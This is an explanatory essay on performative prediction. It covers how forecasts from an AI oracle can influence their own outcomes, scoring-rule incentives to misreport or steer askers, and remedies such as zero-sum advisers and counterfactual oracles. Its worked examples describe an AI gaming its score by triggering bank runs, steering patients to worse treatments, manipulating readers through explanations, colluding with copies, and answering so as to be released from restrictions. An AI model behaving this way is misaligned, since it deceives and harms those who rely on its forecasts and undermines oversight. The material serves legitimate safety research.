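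The paper uses a version of the quadratic rule in which higher is better (the score is 1 minus twice the Brier loss). The first three rows below are the honest reports. The last two are dishonest reports that score better on the same function:

| Announced probability of a run | True probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
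| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

An AI restricted to honest reports would avoid 0.6, because the outcome is hardest to predict there. It would be indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9, since the score is the same whether the bank probably survives or probably fails. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between other fixed points scores worse than at least one of them.

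Once dishonest reports are allowed, the tie is broken, and the report that scores best is that a run is certain. The score favours a run only because of the particular function, which the researchers made up for illustration, and a different function could favour the bank's survival. The more important point is that the score includes no penalty for causing a run.

A designer could try to fix this by adding a bonus of, say, 0.1 to the score whenever the bank survives. On ordinary questions this wouldn't affect honesty, because the bonus doesn't depend on the report. In the bank example, it would make a forecast of about 3% the highest-scoring one. But the designer would then have to decide which outcome is better for every question of this kind, and an oracle was appealing partly because nobody would have to make those decisions.

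Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as a standard of honesty because readers can't conclude anything useful from an announced probability that may be far from the true one. They don't claim that a fixed point is necessarily a good outcome. In this example, an announcement of 0.9 is honest by this standard, but the bank probably fails because of it. Ideally, they write, such a system wouldn't think about how to influence the world.

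### How far the best report is from an honest one

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond the worked case, and that a better scoring rule would not avoid it in general.

For a yes-or-no question under the Brier rule, and a smooth f, any best report other than 0 or 1 satisfies

> r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − ½),

where f′(r) is the slope of f, or how strongly the true probability responds to a small change in the report. In the worked case, the error is 0.2 × 0.267, or about 0.053. The error is zero only if the report is exactly 50% or if the response happens to be flat at exactly that report. Either would be a coincidence.

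Their theorem extends this to other smooth, strictly proper rules and to any number of outcomes. If f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the best report is, with probability 1, not a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome probability zero. In this sense, optimal reports are "almost never" honest. The theorem does not establish the size of the error, which could be tiny.

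Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem either. For every strictly proper rule, and every fixed point that gives each outcome some probability, the world could respond to forecasts in a way that makes that fixed point the only one while some other report still scores higher. The proof starts from an imaginary world where outcome probabilities always match the forecast. There, the AI does best with some more extreme forecast, because an honest forecast of a more predictable event scores better. Slightly weakening the forecast's effect, so that only the original fixed point is accurate, changes the more extreme forecast's score only slightly, so it still scores higher than the fixed point.

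The error does have a limit. Let L be the largest slope of f, the most that the true probabilities can move for each unit of change in the report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best report p satisfies

> ‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L × L_G / γ,

where p and f(p) are lists of probabilities, one for each outcome, and the bars denote the ordinary straight-line distance between them. L_G and γ depend only on the scoring rule. L_G is the fastest rate at which the expected score of an honest forecast can change as the forecast changes, and γ is the least curvature of that score. A rule with high curvature punishes small errors more. For yes-or-no questions the Brier rule has a maximum error of L/2, and a related calculation for the logarithmic rule gives about 0.22L. With L at 0.2, as in the worked case, the reported probability can be off by at most 10 points under the Brier rule and 4.5 under the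 logarithmic one.

If L is less than 1, there is only one fixed point, and under the Brier rule the best report on a yes-or-no question is within L/(2(1 − L)) of that point. When L is 0.2, the two differ by at most 12.5 percentage points.

### Near-honesty for two outcomes, but not for three

For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows L can make the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential rule, which penalizes a given small misreport in proportion to e^(Kr). Setting K = L/ε keeps the best report within ε of the true probability.

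The exponential rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. If L is 1 and the designer wants errors of at most one percentage point, K is 100, and the penalty for a small misreport is about 17 million times larger when the truth is two-thirds than when it is one-half. With L at 0.2, it is 28 times larger, which is still awkward but much less extreme. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI trained this way might learn to predict much less well near one-half, where errors are barely penalized. They also prove that in every proper rule that guarantees a small error, the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

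With three or more outcomes, even this isn't possible. The expected score of an honest forecast can be pictured as a landscape, where each point on the ground is a set of three probabilities and the height is the score. The proof constructs a case in which the true probabilities respond to the report so that moving the report sideways, along a contour line, pushes them uphill. The AI then gains more from the increase in height than it loses from misreporting. A yes-or-no question has no sideways direction, because the report can only go up or down.

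This impossibility result rules out a perfect repair, but leaves open whether some rule could keep errors small enough in practice. For small L, the proof shows only that an error of about 0.013 times L, in straight-line distance, is unavoidable. With L at 0.2, that is about a quarter of a percentage point. The true minimum may be larger.

### The simulation

Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the typical size of the errors by generating 1,000 random cases with five possible outcomes and searching for the best report under the quadratic rule in each. They abandoned the search in 52 cases where it took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the mean straight-line distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100, which is about the distance produced by overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The distance was below 0.076 in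 half of the cases and above 0.138 in a quarter. The best report was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point.

The size of the error correlated only loosely with the strength of the response (about 0.31). It correlated somewhat more with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal probability (0.41). This fits the formula for the Brier rule, where the error is proportional to the report's distance from 50%.

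The researchers acknowledge that this is a toy model. They assumed that the true probabilities respond linearly to the report, and they drew the responses at random instead of estimating them from real forecasts. The simulated forecasts also had a strong influence on the true probabilities. The regression line implies an average L of about 0.56, nearly three times the value in the worked case. The errors would be much smaller for a forecast that few people act on. The researchers didn't train an AI, so the study shows what a perfect maximiser of the score would do, not that any existing system does it.

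### Understated forecasts and audits

Distortions other than exaggeration are also possible. Chan compares two kinds of response to a forecast. In what he calls *drift*, the true probability moves towards the forecast, as in the worked case. In *reversion*, a confident forecast makes the event less certain. His example is an election where a candidate's supporters hear that victory is nearly guaranteed and stay at home.

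Suppose that the candidate would win with probability 0.7 if nobody published a forecast, and that under Chan's formula for reversion the true probability after a report r is 0.7 − 0.8(r − 0.5)². An honest forecaster would report the fixed point, about 0.675. An AI maximizing its expected Brier score would report about 0.648, which would make the true probability about 0.683. The AI would understate the candidate's chances because a lower forecast keeps more supporters voting and makes the result more predictable.

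A reader therefore can't correct for the distortion by adjusting every forecast in the same direction. They would have to know how the audience responds, which the designer in these models doesn't know. Chan found that the choice of scoring rule also depends on the audience's response. Under reversion, two standard rules, the quadratic and the spherical, kept the best report closer to his standard of honesty than the logarithmic rule did, but under drift no rule was best throughout.

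He also considers auditing the forecaster. In his model, an audit is more likely to catch a misreport the further the report is from p, the probability that the event would have had without any influence. For drift under the Brier rule, with a response of strength α and an expected audit penalty of (k/2)(r − p)², the best report is

> r = p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

provided that this lies between 0 and 1 and that k is larger than 4α − 2. With no audit (k = 0), a p of 0.7 and an α of 0.2, this gives the 0.767 of the worked case. Raising k to 2 brings the best report down to 0.725, and raising it to 10 brings it down to 0.707. No finite penalty brings it all the way to 0.7. Like the penalty for inaccuracy, the expected audit penalty is negligible for very small misreports, while the gain from influence is not. Chan proves this for every strictly proper rule and for both kinds of response,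 except when p is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1.

Chan's own solution is to make the score constant, so that only the audit affects the reward. This is like paying an expert a fixed salary and punishing them if they are caught misreporting. He acknowledges three difficulties. It isn't clear how to fine an algorithm. The audit assumes that someone can tell how far the report was from p, and anyone who could do that reliably would have less need of a forecaster. A fixed salary also gives the forecaster little reason to find out the truth.

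Another problem with using p as the standard of honesty is that reporting p is accurate under drift but not under reversion, where the forecast itself changes the probability. In the election example, reporting 0.7 makes the true probability 0.668, so an audit would punish the accurate report of 0.675 and spare the inaccurate report of 0.7. Chan notes that it remains unclear what should count as manipulation when every possible forecast changes the outcome.

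### When no accurate forecast exists

So far there has always been at least one honest report to compare with. Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, describes situations in which there is none. If forecasters predict few Covid cases, the government doesn't impose a lockdown, many people fall ill, and the forecast is wrong. If they predict many cases, the government imposes a lockdown, few people fall ill, and that forecast is wrong too.

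His numerical example works the same way. An event has probability 0.8 if nobody acts to prevent it, but a forecast above 0.5 triggers action that cuts the probability to 0.25. Any forecast above 0.5 is therefore too high, and any forecast of 0.5 or less is too low because nobody acts and the probability stays at 0.8.

If the response were continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast could only cause a tiny change in the true probability, this couldn't happen. The difference between the true probability and the forecast, f(r) − r, can't be negative at a forecast of 0 or positive at a forecast of 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If the difference changes continuously between those two points, it must be zero at some forecast, and that forecast is accurate. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for more than two outcomes. In Boeken's example, f jumps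 from 0.8 to 0.25 as the forecast passes 0.5, so the difference goes from +0.3 to −0.25 without being zero.

An accurate forecast becomes possible again if officials respond less abruptly. Suppose they never act on a forecast below 0.4, always act on one above 0.6, and become steadily more likely to act in between. Then a forecast of about 0.507 is accurate, because officials act on it with a probability of about 0.53, which makes the true probability 0.507. Boeken instead proposes forecasting separately what would happen with and without the action.

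The Brier rule still ranks the reports when none is accurate. In the example with the sharp threshold, the best-scoring report is exactly 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. It doesn't trigger any action, so the event happens with probability 0.8. A report of 0.51 would have triggered the action and cut that probability to 0.25, with an expected loss of about 0.255. The two scores are nearly equal, although the public is more than three times as likely to suffer the event after the report of 0.5.

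### Which questions leave a path open

Most questions, including many that people ask an AI, aren't like this. No answer can change the year a bridge opened, whether a number is prime, or whether it rains tomorrow. For such questions L is zero, and the classical guarantee of honest reporting holds.

But whether the guarantee applies depends on whether readers of the answer can still affect the outcome, including the record used for scoring, rather than on the subject of the question. An AI's answer can't change whether a mathematical conjecture is true, but it could change whether somebody proves it by 2030, since putting the chance near zero could discourage the people who would have found the proof. Similarly, a forecast can't change tomorrow's rain, but Boeken lists the temperature forecasts of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, as performative because they influence policy and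 so influence temperatures. Even a question about the past can be affected if people can change the record. Gamblers tried to get the report of the missile at Beit Shemesh changed after it had exploded.

When a prediction can influence its own outcome, the problem's importance depends on how strong that influence is. In the worked case, the AI gains about 0.0027 by exaggerating. If the multiplier is 0.01 instead of 0.2, it gains only about 0.000004, because for weak responses the gain shrinks with the square of the multiplier. Random variation in outcomes would probably hide such a small reward during training. One person who privately asks who will win a national election can do very little to change the result, but if millions of people ask the same system and get similar answers, the relevant influence is their combined response. Neither Oesterheld and colleagues nor Chan estimate this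 response for any real forecast, so their results don't show how many of the questions people actually ask are affected to a worrying degree.

The models may also understate the problem, because they let the forecaster influence people only through the reported probability. The forecaster then has to sacrifice accuracy to gain influence, which limits how much it influences people. A language model usually writes an explanation as well, and if only the probability is scored, it can use the explanation to influence readers without lowering its score. An AI could describe the bank's finances in alarming terms and then report whatever probability is accurate for alarmed readers. Its forecasts would be well calibrated, and checking their accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

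Designers can also avoid some performative questions by asking about the near future. Boeken and colleagues cite a group of Covid forecasters who kept to short horizons, over which they expected still-unknown public-health measures to have little effect on the numbers. But a government deciding on such measures needs to know what will happen further ahead.

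## Advice that steers the asker towards the predictable option

A forecaster can sometimes avoid self-defeating predictions by making *conditional forecasts*, which are forecasts of what would happen if somebody took a given action. In the Covid example, the forecaster can predict the number of cases with a lockdown and the number without one. The government may still react to the forecasts, but they already cover both of its options, so its choice can't make either of them wrong. The IPCC similarly forecasts temperatures for several levels of emissions.

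Boeken and colleagues prove that an accurate conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed actions. If it also affects the outcome in some other way, there may be none. For example, a patient who hears that a treatment has a low chance of success might take it anyway but skip the exercises that go with it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a professor choosing a restaurant. A forecast that he won't enjoy his meal at one of them could lead him to order something cheap there. Listing actions in more detail, such as which dish he orders, reduces this influence. Boeken and colleagues also assume that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. If doctors reserve a treatment for their sickest patients, its past results are a poor guide to how well it would work for anyone else.

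Even when accurate conditional forecasts exist, the usual scores don't always reward them, because the asker uses the forecasts to make a decision that determines which forecast gets tested.

### Two treatments

Suppose a patient can have treatment A, which works with probability 0.5, or treatment B, which works with probability 0.25. An AI adviser knows both probabilities. The patient will take whichever treatment the adviser gives the higher forecast, and the adviser's score is the Brier loss on that forecast. The other forecast goes unscored because there is no outcome to compare it with. Boeken and colleagues adapted this example from Othman and Sandholm, who appear to have been the first to analyse the problem formally, in 2010.

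| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Treatment taken | Chance of success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | B | 0.25 | 0.2775 |

In the first row, the adviser reports honestly and the patient takes treatment A. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible for an honest forecast, because an outcome with a 50% chance is the hardest to predict. In the second row, the adviser understates A's chances, so the patient takes B, which the adviser has forecast correctly. The expected loss falls to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which improves the adviser's score, but the patient's chance of success drops from 50% to 25%.

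The only false number in that report is the forecast for A, which nobody tests because the patient doesn't take A. Overstating B's chances, as in the third row, gives the adviser a worse score than honesty would. To make B look better than an honestly reported A, the adviser would have to give B a chance above 0.5, and the penalty for that error is larger than the gain from the easier prediction.

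Influence made the forecaster in the bank run somewhat less accurate, but it doesn't reduce the adviser's accuracy here. A clinic that checked the adviser's record would find that treatments it had given a 25% chance of success worked 25% of the time.

The adviser favours whichever treatment has the more predictable result. If A worked 90% of the time, the adviser would have no reason to steer the patient away from it. The conflict arises when the better option is also the more uncertain one, like a risky operation that might cure the patient. The adviser would prefer a treatment that worked one time in a hundred even to B, since its expected loss would be about 0.01. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), describe an extreme case in which the best action has several equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to end badly. An adviser scored on accuracy alone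 always prefers to recommend the action that is certain to end badly.

A patient who takes treatment B never finds out what treatment A would have done, but someone who leaves their umbrella at home can still find out whether it rained, so they know afterwards how both choices would have turned out. For decisions like the one about the umbrella, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a way to score the recommended action against an outside outcome, whether or not the asker followed the recommendation.

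### Why accuracy alone is not enough

A *decision rule* turns forecasts into an action. The patient uses the *max rule*, which takes the option with the best forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved that the max rule doesn't work with any *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike and so can be applied without knowing whether recovery is better than relapse. As Hudson explains their result, no symmetric rule guarantees that the adviser's best-scoring report is honest about the best action and leads the asker to take it. The Brier and logarithmic rules are both symmetric. In the treatment example, the logarithmic rule also favours B, with an expected loss of 0.56 against 0.69 for A.

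The result also matters for decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. A company choosing between two strategies would open a betting market on its results under each one, follow the strategy with the better forecast and cancel all bets on the other. This creates an incentive problem, because a trader who bets against a strategy gets the money back if the company then rejects it. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, Othman and Sandholm seem to have been the first to point this out.

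In the treatment example, the one forecast that gets tested is accurate. Boeken gives a case with the same two probabilities where the tested forecast is false, because the adviser scores better by reporting 0.4 for both treatments than by reporting the truth. Something similar happens if A is an operation and B a pill, and the patient will take the pill if its chance of working is at least 0.4. Honest forecasts lead to the operation, with an expected loss of 0.25. A forecast of 0.4 for the pill leads the patient to take it, and the expected loss is then 0.15² + 0.1875 = 0.21, which is lower even though it includes a penalty of 0.15² for the false forecast.

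The impossibility theorem of Boeken and colleagues generalises this. It applies to any scoring rule for which some outcomes are enough easier to forecast than others. More exactly, there must be a hard case, an easy case and a false forecast of the easy case such that

> loss(honest, hard) > loss(false, easy) > loss(honest, easy).

For the operation and the pill, the three losses are 0.25, 0.21 and 0.1875. Scores under a strictly proper rule have to vary with how hard the outcome is to predict, because a rule that rewarded all honest forecasts equally would have to reward dishonest ones just as much.

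To prove the theorem, Boeken and colleagues construct an asker who takes the easy option only after hearing the false forecast. An honest adviser then always has to predict the hard case, and the false forecast scores better. So even if accurate conditional forecasts exist, the score doesn't reward them under every decision rule. A score could still work when the asker's decision rule is known, and one does for the max rule, though it no longer measures only accuracy.

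The theorem also covers askers who sometimes choose at random. Suppose the patient ignores the forecasts half the time and tosses a coin to choose between the operation and the pill. The adviser's expected loss is about 0.234 if it is honest and 0.22 if it reports 0.4 for the pill. Random choice alone doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, but it helps if the score also corrects for how likely each choice was.

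### Choosing at random some of the time

Chen and colleagues proposed this correction in 2011. As Oesterheld and Conitzer explain it, the adviser gives a forecast for every action, and the asker then picks an action at random. The action that looks best is usually the most likely to be picked, but every action must have some chance. The score for the chosen action's forecast is divided by the probability of choosing that action.

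Suppose the patient takes the treatment with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. The loss on the unlikely choice counts ten times, but it arises only one time in ten, so the two effects cancel. On average, the adviser is scored as if the patient had tried both treatments. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, whichever treatment looks better. Reporting 0.2 for A adds 0.3² = 0.09, and steering the patient to B no longer lowers the adviser's loss.

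*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same scaling to score several programs that advise on repeated choices. The score is zero for any action the decision rule would never take, so forecasts about those actions again go untested.

This method rewards honest forecasts for all the options, not just the one the asker takes. The score also doesn't need the asker's values, since it treats recovery and relapse alike. But the asker has to take the worse option some of the time, which in this example lowers the patient's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.475. Making the random choices rarer reduces this loss, but it also makes tests of the other treatment rarer, so each result counts for more. If the other treatment is tested one time in a thousand, its result counts a thousand times as much. Hudson points out that training an AI with such small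 probabilities would take enormous amounts of data.

He also doubts that people could commit to a random choice when one option is disastrous, or that they would know the exact probabilities of their choices. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate could replace the exact probabilities. The remedy suits a hospital that already assigns patients to two treatments at random in a trial, because the hospital knows the probabilities and has accepted the drawbacks of choosing at random. It would be much less suitable for a government deciding whether to go to war.

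### Paying the adviser by results

Another remedy is to reward the adviser when the asker gets the outcome they want. If the adviser earns one point when the patient recovers and nothing otherwise, recommending A earns 0.5 points on average and recommending B earns 0.25, so the adviser does better by recommending the better treatment. But this scoring doesn't reward accurate probabilities, since reporting 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B would earn the same as reporting the correct ones.

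Oesterheld and Conitzer get both by selling the adviser shares in the result. Suppose a share pays one point if the patient recovers, and its price rises from zero as the adviser buys, reaching 0.1 after a tenth of a share and 0.5 after half a share. The adviser buys until the price reaches its estimate of the share's value. If it has recommended A, it buys half a share for a total of 0.125 and expects 0.25 back, a profit of 0.125. If it has recommended B, it buys a quarter of a share and expects a profit of about 0.031. It therefore recommends A, and the amount it buys shows that it gives A a probability of 0.5.

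With only two outcomes, this score is closely related to the Brier rule. Doubling the adviser's profit gives exactly

> 1 point for recovery − Brier loss.

The bonus for recovery fixes the incentive, but someone has to decide that recovery is the good outcome. This is easy when a patient who wants to get well is choosing between two treatments. For a question about national policy, deciding which outcome is good brings back the disagreements about values that an oracle was supposed to avoid.

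Treatments usually have more than two possible outcomes, such as full recovery, recovery with lasting damage, and death. The asker then has to give each outcome a number (a *utility*), and the adviser's stake pays in proportion to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a score can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected utility, not about the separate probability of death. Any extra reward for predicting the details would be easier to earn on some actions than on others, so the adviser would again have a reason to steer the asker towards those actions.

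Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit when the asker knows that no two options are nearly equal in value. If the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ, the adviser's reward can be the asker's utility plus Δ times an ordinary accuracy score, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy bonus is then too small to justify recommending a worse action, but it still rewards an accurate forecast of everything that might follow from the best one. The asker has to know Δ before hearing any advice, which they think might be reasonable for a yes-or-no choice about something risky with a large possible reward, such as an operation or a bold marketing campaign.

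Hudson's main objection is that people find it hard to state their utilities. He adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the asker wants, or their ability to report it honestly. If the score uses the patient's rating of the result, an adviser could score well by recommending a drug that leaves patients ill but content, which makes the score an approval objective again.

The method also assumes that the adviser cares only about its score. An adviser built by the company that sells treatment B might benefit more from selling B than from its share in the patient's recovery. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that keep experts truthful even when they have their own stake in the decision. It claims to be the first work to do so.

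Oesterheld and Conitzer find further restrictions when there are several advisers and any of them might hold information that changes the decision. No adviser may profit if the asker's project fails, so advisers can't bet against it as traders do in an ordinary market. The asker also can't pay advisers according to how much they change the forecasts, so some would earn a reward for information that turns out to be worthless.

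### Scoring only the avoidable error

An adviser gains from steering patients to B because the second term of the expected Brier loss, (r − q)² + q(1 − q), is smaller for B. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose to score only the first term, the gap between the forecast and the best achievable one, which they call the *performative divergence*. An honest forecast scores zero for either treatment, so the adviser no longer gains from B's predictability.

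The difficulty is that the asker doesn't know q. One patient either recovers or doesn't, and this isn't enough to estimate how far a forecast of 0.5 was from the true probability. With at least two patients on the same treatment, Boeken and colleagues can correct for the effect of chance. If n patients take a treatment, a share p̂ of them recover and the forecast was r, the estimated gap is

> (p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

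The subtracted term removes the part of the squared difference that comes from chance. For two patients on treatment A and an honest forecast of 0.5, the estimate is 0.25 if both have the same result and −0.25 if only one recovers. Each case has probability one half, so the estimate averages zero, as it should for an honest forecast. With a forecast of 0.7, it would average 0.04, the square of the forecast's 0.2 error. The formula can't be used with only one patient because it would divide by zero.

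Boeken and colleagues prove that the incentive is correct with two or more observations, however noisy the estimate. But the observations have to be independent and come from people who received the same forecast. A clinic that treats hundreds of similar patients could provide them, but a country deciding once whether to join a currency union couldn't.

The divergence score doesn't include the asker's values, but it also doesn't give the adviser a reason to help. If the adviser reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the patient takes B, the forecast for B is correct, and the expected score is a perfect zero, the same as for the honest report. The adviser no longer gains by steering the patient to the worse treatment, but it loses nothing either, so any other motive could decide what it reports. Similarly, if somebody could somehow repeat the bank run, announcements of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all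 get the same score.

### Setting advisers against each other

Hudson's solution doesn't need repeated observations. Two or more advisers give forecasts for the same options, and after the asker acts, each adviser's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The scores always add up to zero. For two advisers with forecasts r₁ and r₂, the first one's expected score under the Brier rule is

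> (r₂ − q)² − (r₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q) cancels because an easy question helps both advisers equally, so an adviser can do well only by being closer to the truth than its rival.

The asker also has to combine the forecasts sensibly. In Hudson's main version, the asker uses the more favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that looks best. If the first adviser understates A at 0.2 but the second honestly gives it 0.5, the patient still takes A, and the first adviser loses by 0.09. If both understate A, the patient takes B and both score zero, but either adviser could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A. If the first adviser instead overstates B at 0.6, the patient takes B, and an honest rival wins by 0.35², or about 0.12.

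Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a situation where no adviser can gain by changing only its own report), the asker takes the best action and all the advisers report honestly about it. Their forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, though not too drastically. The asker's preferences affect the choice of action but don't enter the score, and nobody has to choose at random. He also proves that among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

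With two advisers, the asker can average their forecasts instead of going by the most favourable one, which may seem reckless if the advisers disagree. This works provided the asker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest adviser may not be able to outweigh the rest, but Hudson shows that occasionally leaving out a random adviser restores the result. The asker can handle a long list of options by repeatedly halving it and asking which half to keep, so a thousand options take only about ten comparisons.

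Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and the training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Without the zero-sum score, the models became the most accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the simulated user's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. The zero-sum score reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it, but only when the competing forecasts differed slightly. When a model competed against an exact copy of its own forecasts, it improved no faster than it did with the reward removed. Hudson has not tested the method on real data.

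The theorems assume that every adviser knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that only the first adviser knows them, and the second sincerely believes that A works with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.45. If the first adviser is honest, the patient takes A, and the first adviser outscores the second by 0.1² = 0.01. If the first adviser reports 0.4 for A instead, the patient takes B, where the second adviser's forecast is less accurate, and the first adviser wins by 0.2² = 0.04. So the better-informed adviser gains by steering the patient to the worse treatment. Hudson acknowledges that the theory doesn't yet cover advisers with different information. He takes some reassurance from the simulation, where the competing forecasts disagreed without becoming dishonest, but those disagreements came from randomly switching off parts of one model, not from one adviser knowing something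 the other didn't.

The advisers also have to compete. Two advisers can't both gain from a secret agreement, because their scores add up to zero, but neither has to lose. If both understate A, each scores zero, as they would if both were honest, and the agreement fails only if one tries to outscore the other. Two copies of the same AI might never try if each expects the other to make the same choice. With three or more advisers, a group could also cooperate against the rest. Hudson finds that groups coordinating to raise their own scores can even help the asker, because they can expose a dishonest adviser. His theorems don't cover advisers that care about something other than their scores.

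## Methods that ignore the answer's effects

The remedies for steering change the score so that the AI no longer gains from its effect on the asker's decision. Another approach prevents an answer's effects from influencing the score, so the AI gains nothing from them, however well it can foresee them.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the *counterfactual oracle*. It works in four steps:

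1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The AI commits to an answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. With some small probability, a random draw causes an *erasure*. Nobody ever sees the answer, which goes to an automatic judge instead. The judge waits for the outcome, applies a proper scoring rule and gives the AI its reward.
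4. If there is no erasure, the AI shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

> R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the true value, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only an erased answer can earn anything, and an erased answer can't affect F because nobody has read it. The usual guarantee for proper scoring rules then holds again, and the AI does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

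Suppose a share will be worth either 80 or 120, with equal probability, if no forecast is published. The honest forecast is the average, 100, and its expected squared error is 20² = 400. Suppose also that people trust the AI so much that publishing a forecast of 0 would bankrupt the company and make the share worthless, while publishing a forecast of 100 would change nothing.

| Forecast | Expected loss if people read it | Expected loss if nobody reads it |
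|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 0 | 0 | 10,400 |

An ordinary oracle, whose score covers the answers people read, gets its best score by forecasting 0, which ruins the company. A counterfactual oracle can lose points only in the last column. If erasures happen 1% of the time, its overall expected loss is 4 for a forecast of 100 and 104 for a forecast of 0. It could still ruin the company by answering 0 on a day when people read the answer, but it would gain nothing.

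Armstrong and O'Rorke deliberately assume the worst about the AI's abilities. In their model, at least one possible answer would lead people to release the AI from its restrictions, and an ordinary oracle gets the highest possible reward if it is released. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from giving that answer, because its episode ends before anyone can act on the answer.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows which connections the design removes by drawing a separate diagram for each result of the random draw. When people read the answer, the score is zero whatever happens, so no arrow leads into the score. When nobody reads the answer, the outcome affects the score, but the answer does not affect the outcome. The AI therefore never has both a reason to change the outcome and a way to do it.

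Another 2019 paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues), combines the two cases in a *twin network*, a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The score depends only on the second copy, so no path leads from the answer's effects in the first copy to the score.

In the variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only inside the AI's model of the world. The AI learns a model from its observations, then plans in an altered copy where people always see a blank screen. It finds the text that would best predict events in that copy and displays it in the real world. People never lose a real answer, but the AI has a harder learning problem. If the real screen is never blank, the AI has no direct evidence of what people do when it is. The paper suggests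 using occasions when the screen showed the answer to an unrelated question, which told people as little about the current question as a blank screen would. The real erasures in Armstrong and O'Rorke's version provide the missing evidence directly.

### What it costs to leave answers unread

The answer describes a world in which nobody read it, and the asker's world may differ. Armstrong and O'Rorke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The only forecast that would stay accurate for it after publication is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on answers erased before anyone read them,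 but not on published ones.

An asker who knew how the public reacts could work out 7.8 from the forecast of 6, but real askers rarely know this. The gap matters little when few people act on the answer. With warnings, people often want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. In Boeken's example, where no published forecast could be accurate, a counterfactual oracle would answer 0.8, the probability if nobody acts. Officials would learn from this what they would be preventing.

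The world in which nobody reads the AI's answer also differs slightly from a world without the AI. If a newspaper normally prints the AI's forecast about a bank, depositors may take an empty column as bad news. The AI's best answer would include the effect of that empty column.

The judge has to measure the outcome reasonably soon and without help from anyone who has read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, people test the treatment and the result reaches the judge. They also assume that no answer can manipulate the judge, which is easier to believe if the judge compares two numbers than if it is a language model that reads an essay.

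Collecting training data also takes many questions. At an erasure rate of 1%, a developer who wants 1,000 scored answers needs about 100,000 questions. The rate can be higher during training, when nobody needs the answers, but in real use every erasure leaves somebody without one. A health ministry that asked whether a new virus will spread might have to decide without the AI's answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke rule out asking another AI instead, because the first AI might predict this and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second AI's forecast.

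People are most tempted to break these rules when the question is most important. If ministers would retrieve an erased answer in an emergency, an AI that could predict this would again have a reason to influence them. If they exempted emergencies from erasure, no answer to an emergency question would receive a reward. The accuracy of those answers would then depend on whether the AI treated emergencies like the questions in its training.

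Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, avoids erasures. People read every answer and every answer is scored, but the AI must choose from a short list that its owners consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". For instance, it could predict which company on a list will have the best-performing shares next week. Its score would range from 1 if that company comes first to 0 if it comes last. A question about which research project to fund is harder to score, because nobody sees what the rejected projects would have achieved. Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest funding the AI's choice along with a random one from the list, then rewarding the AI for how much better its choice does.

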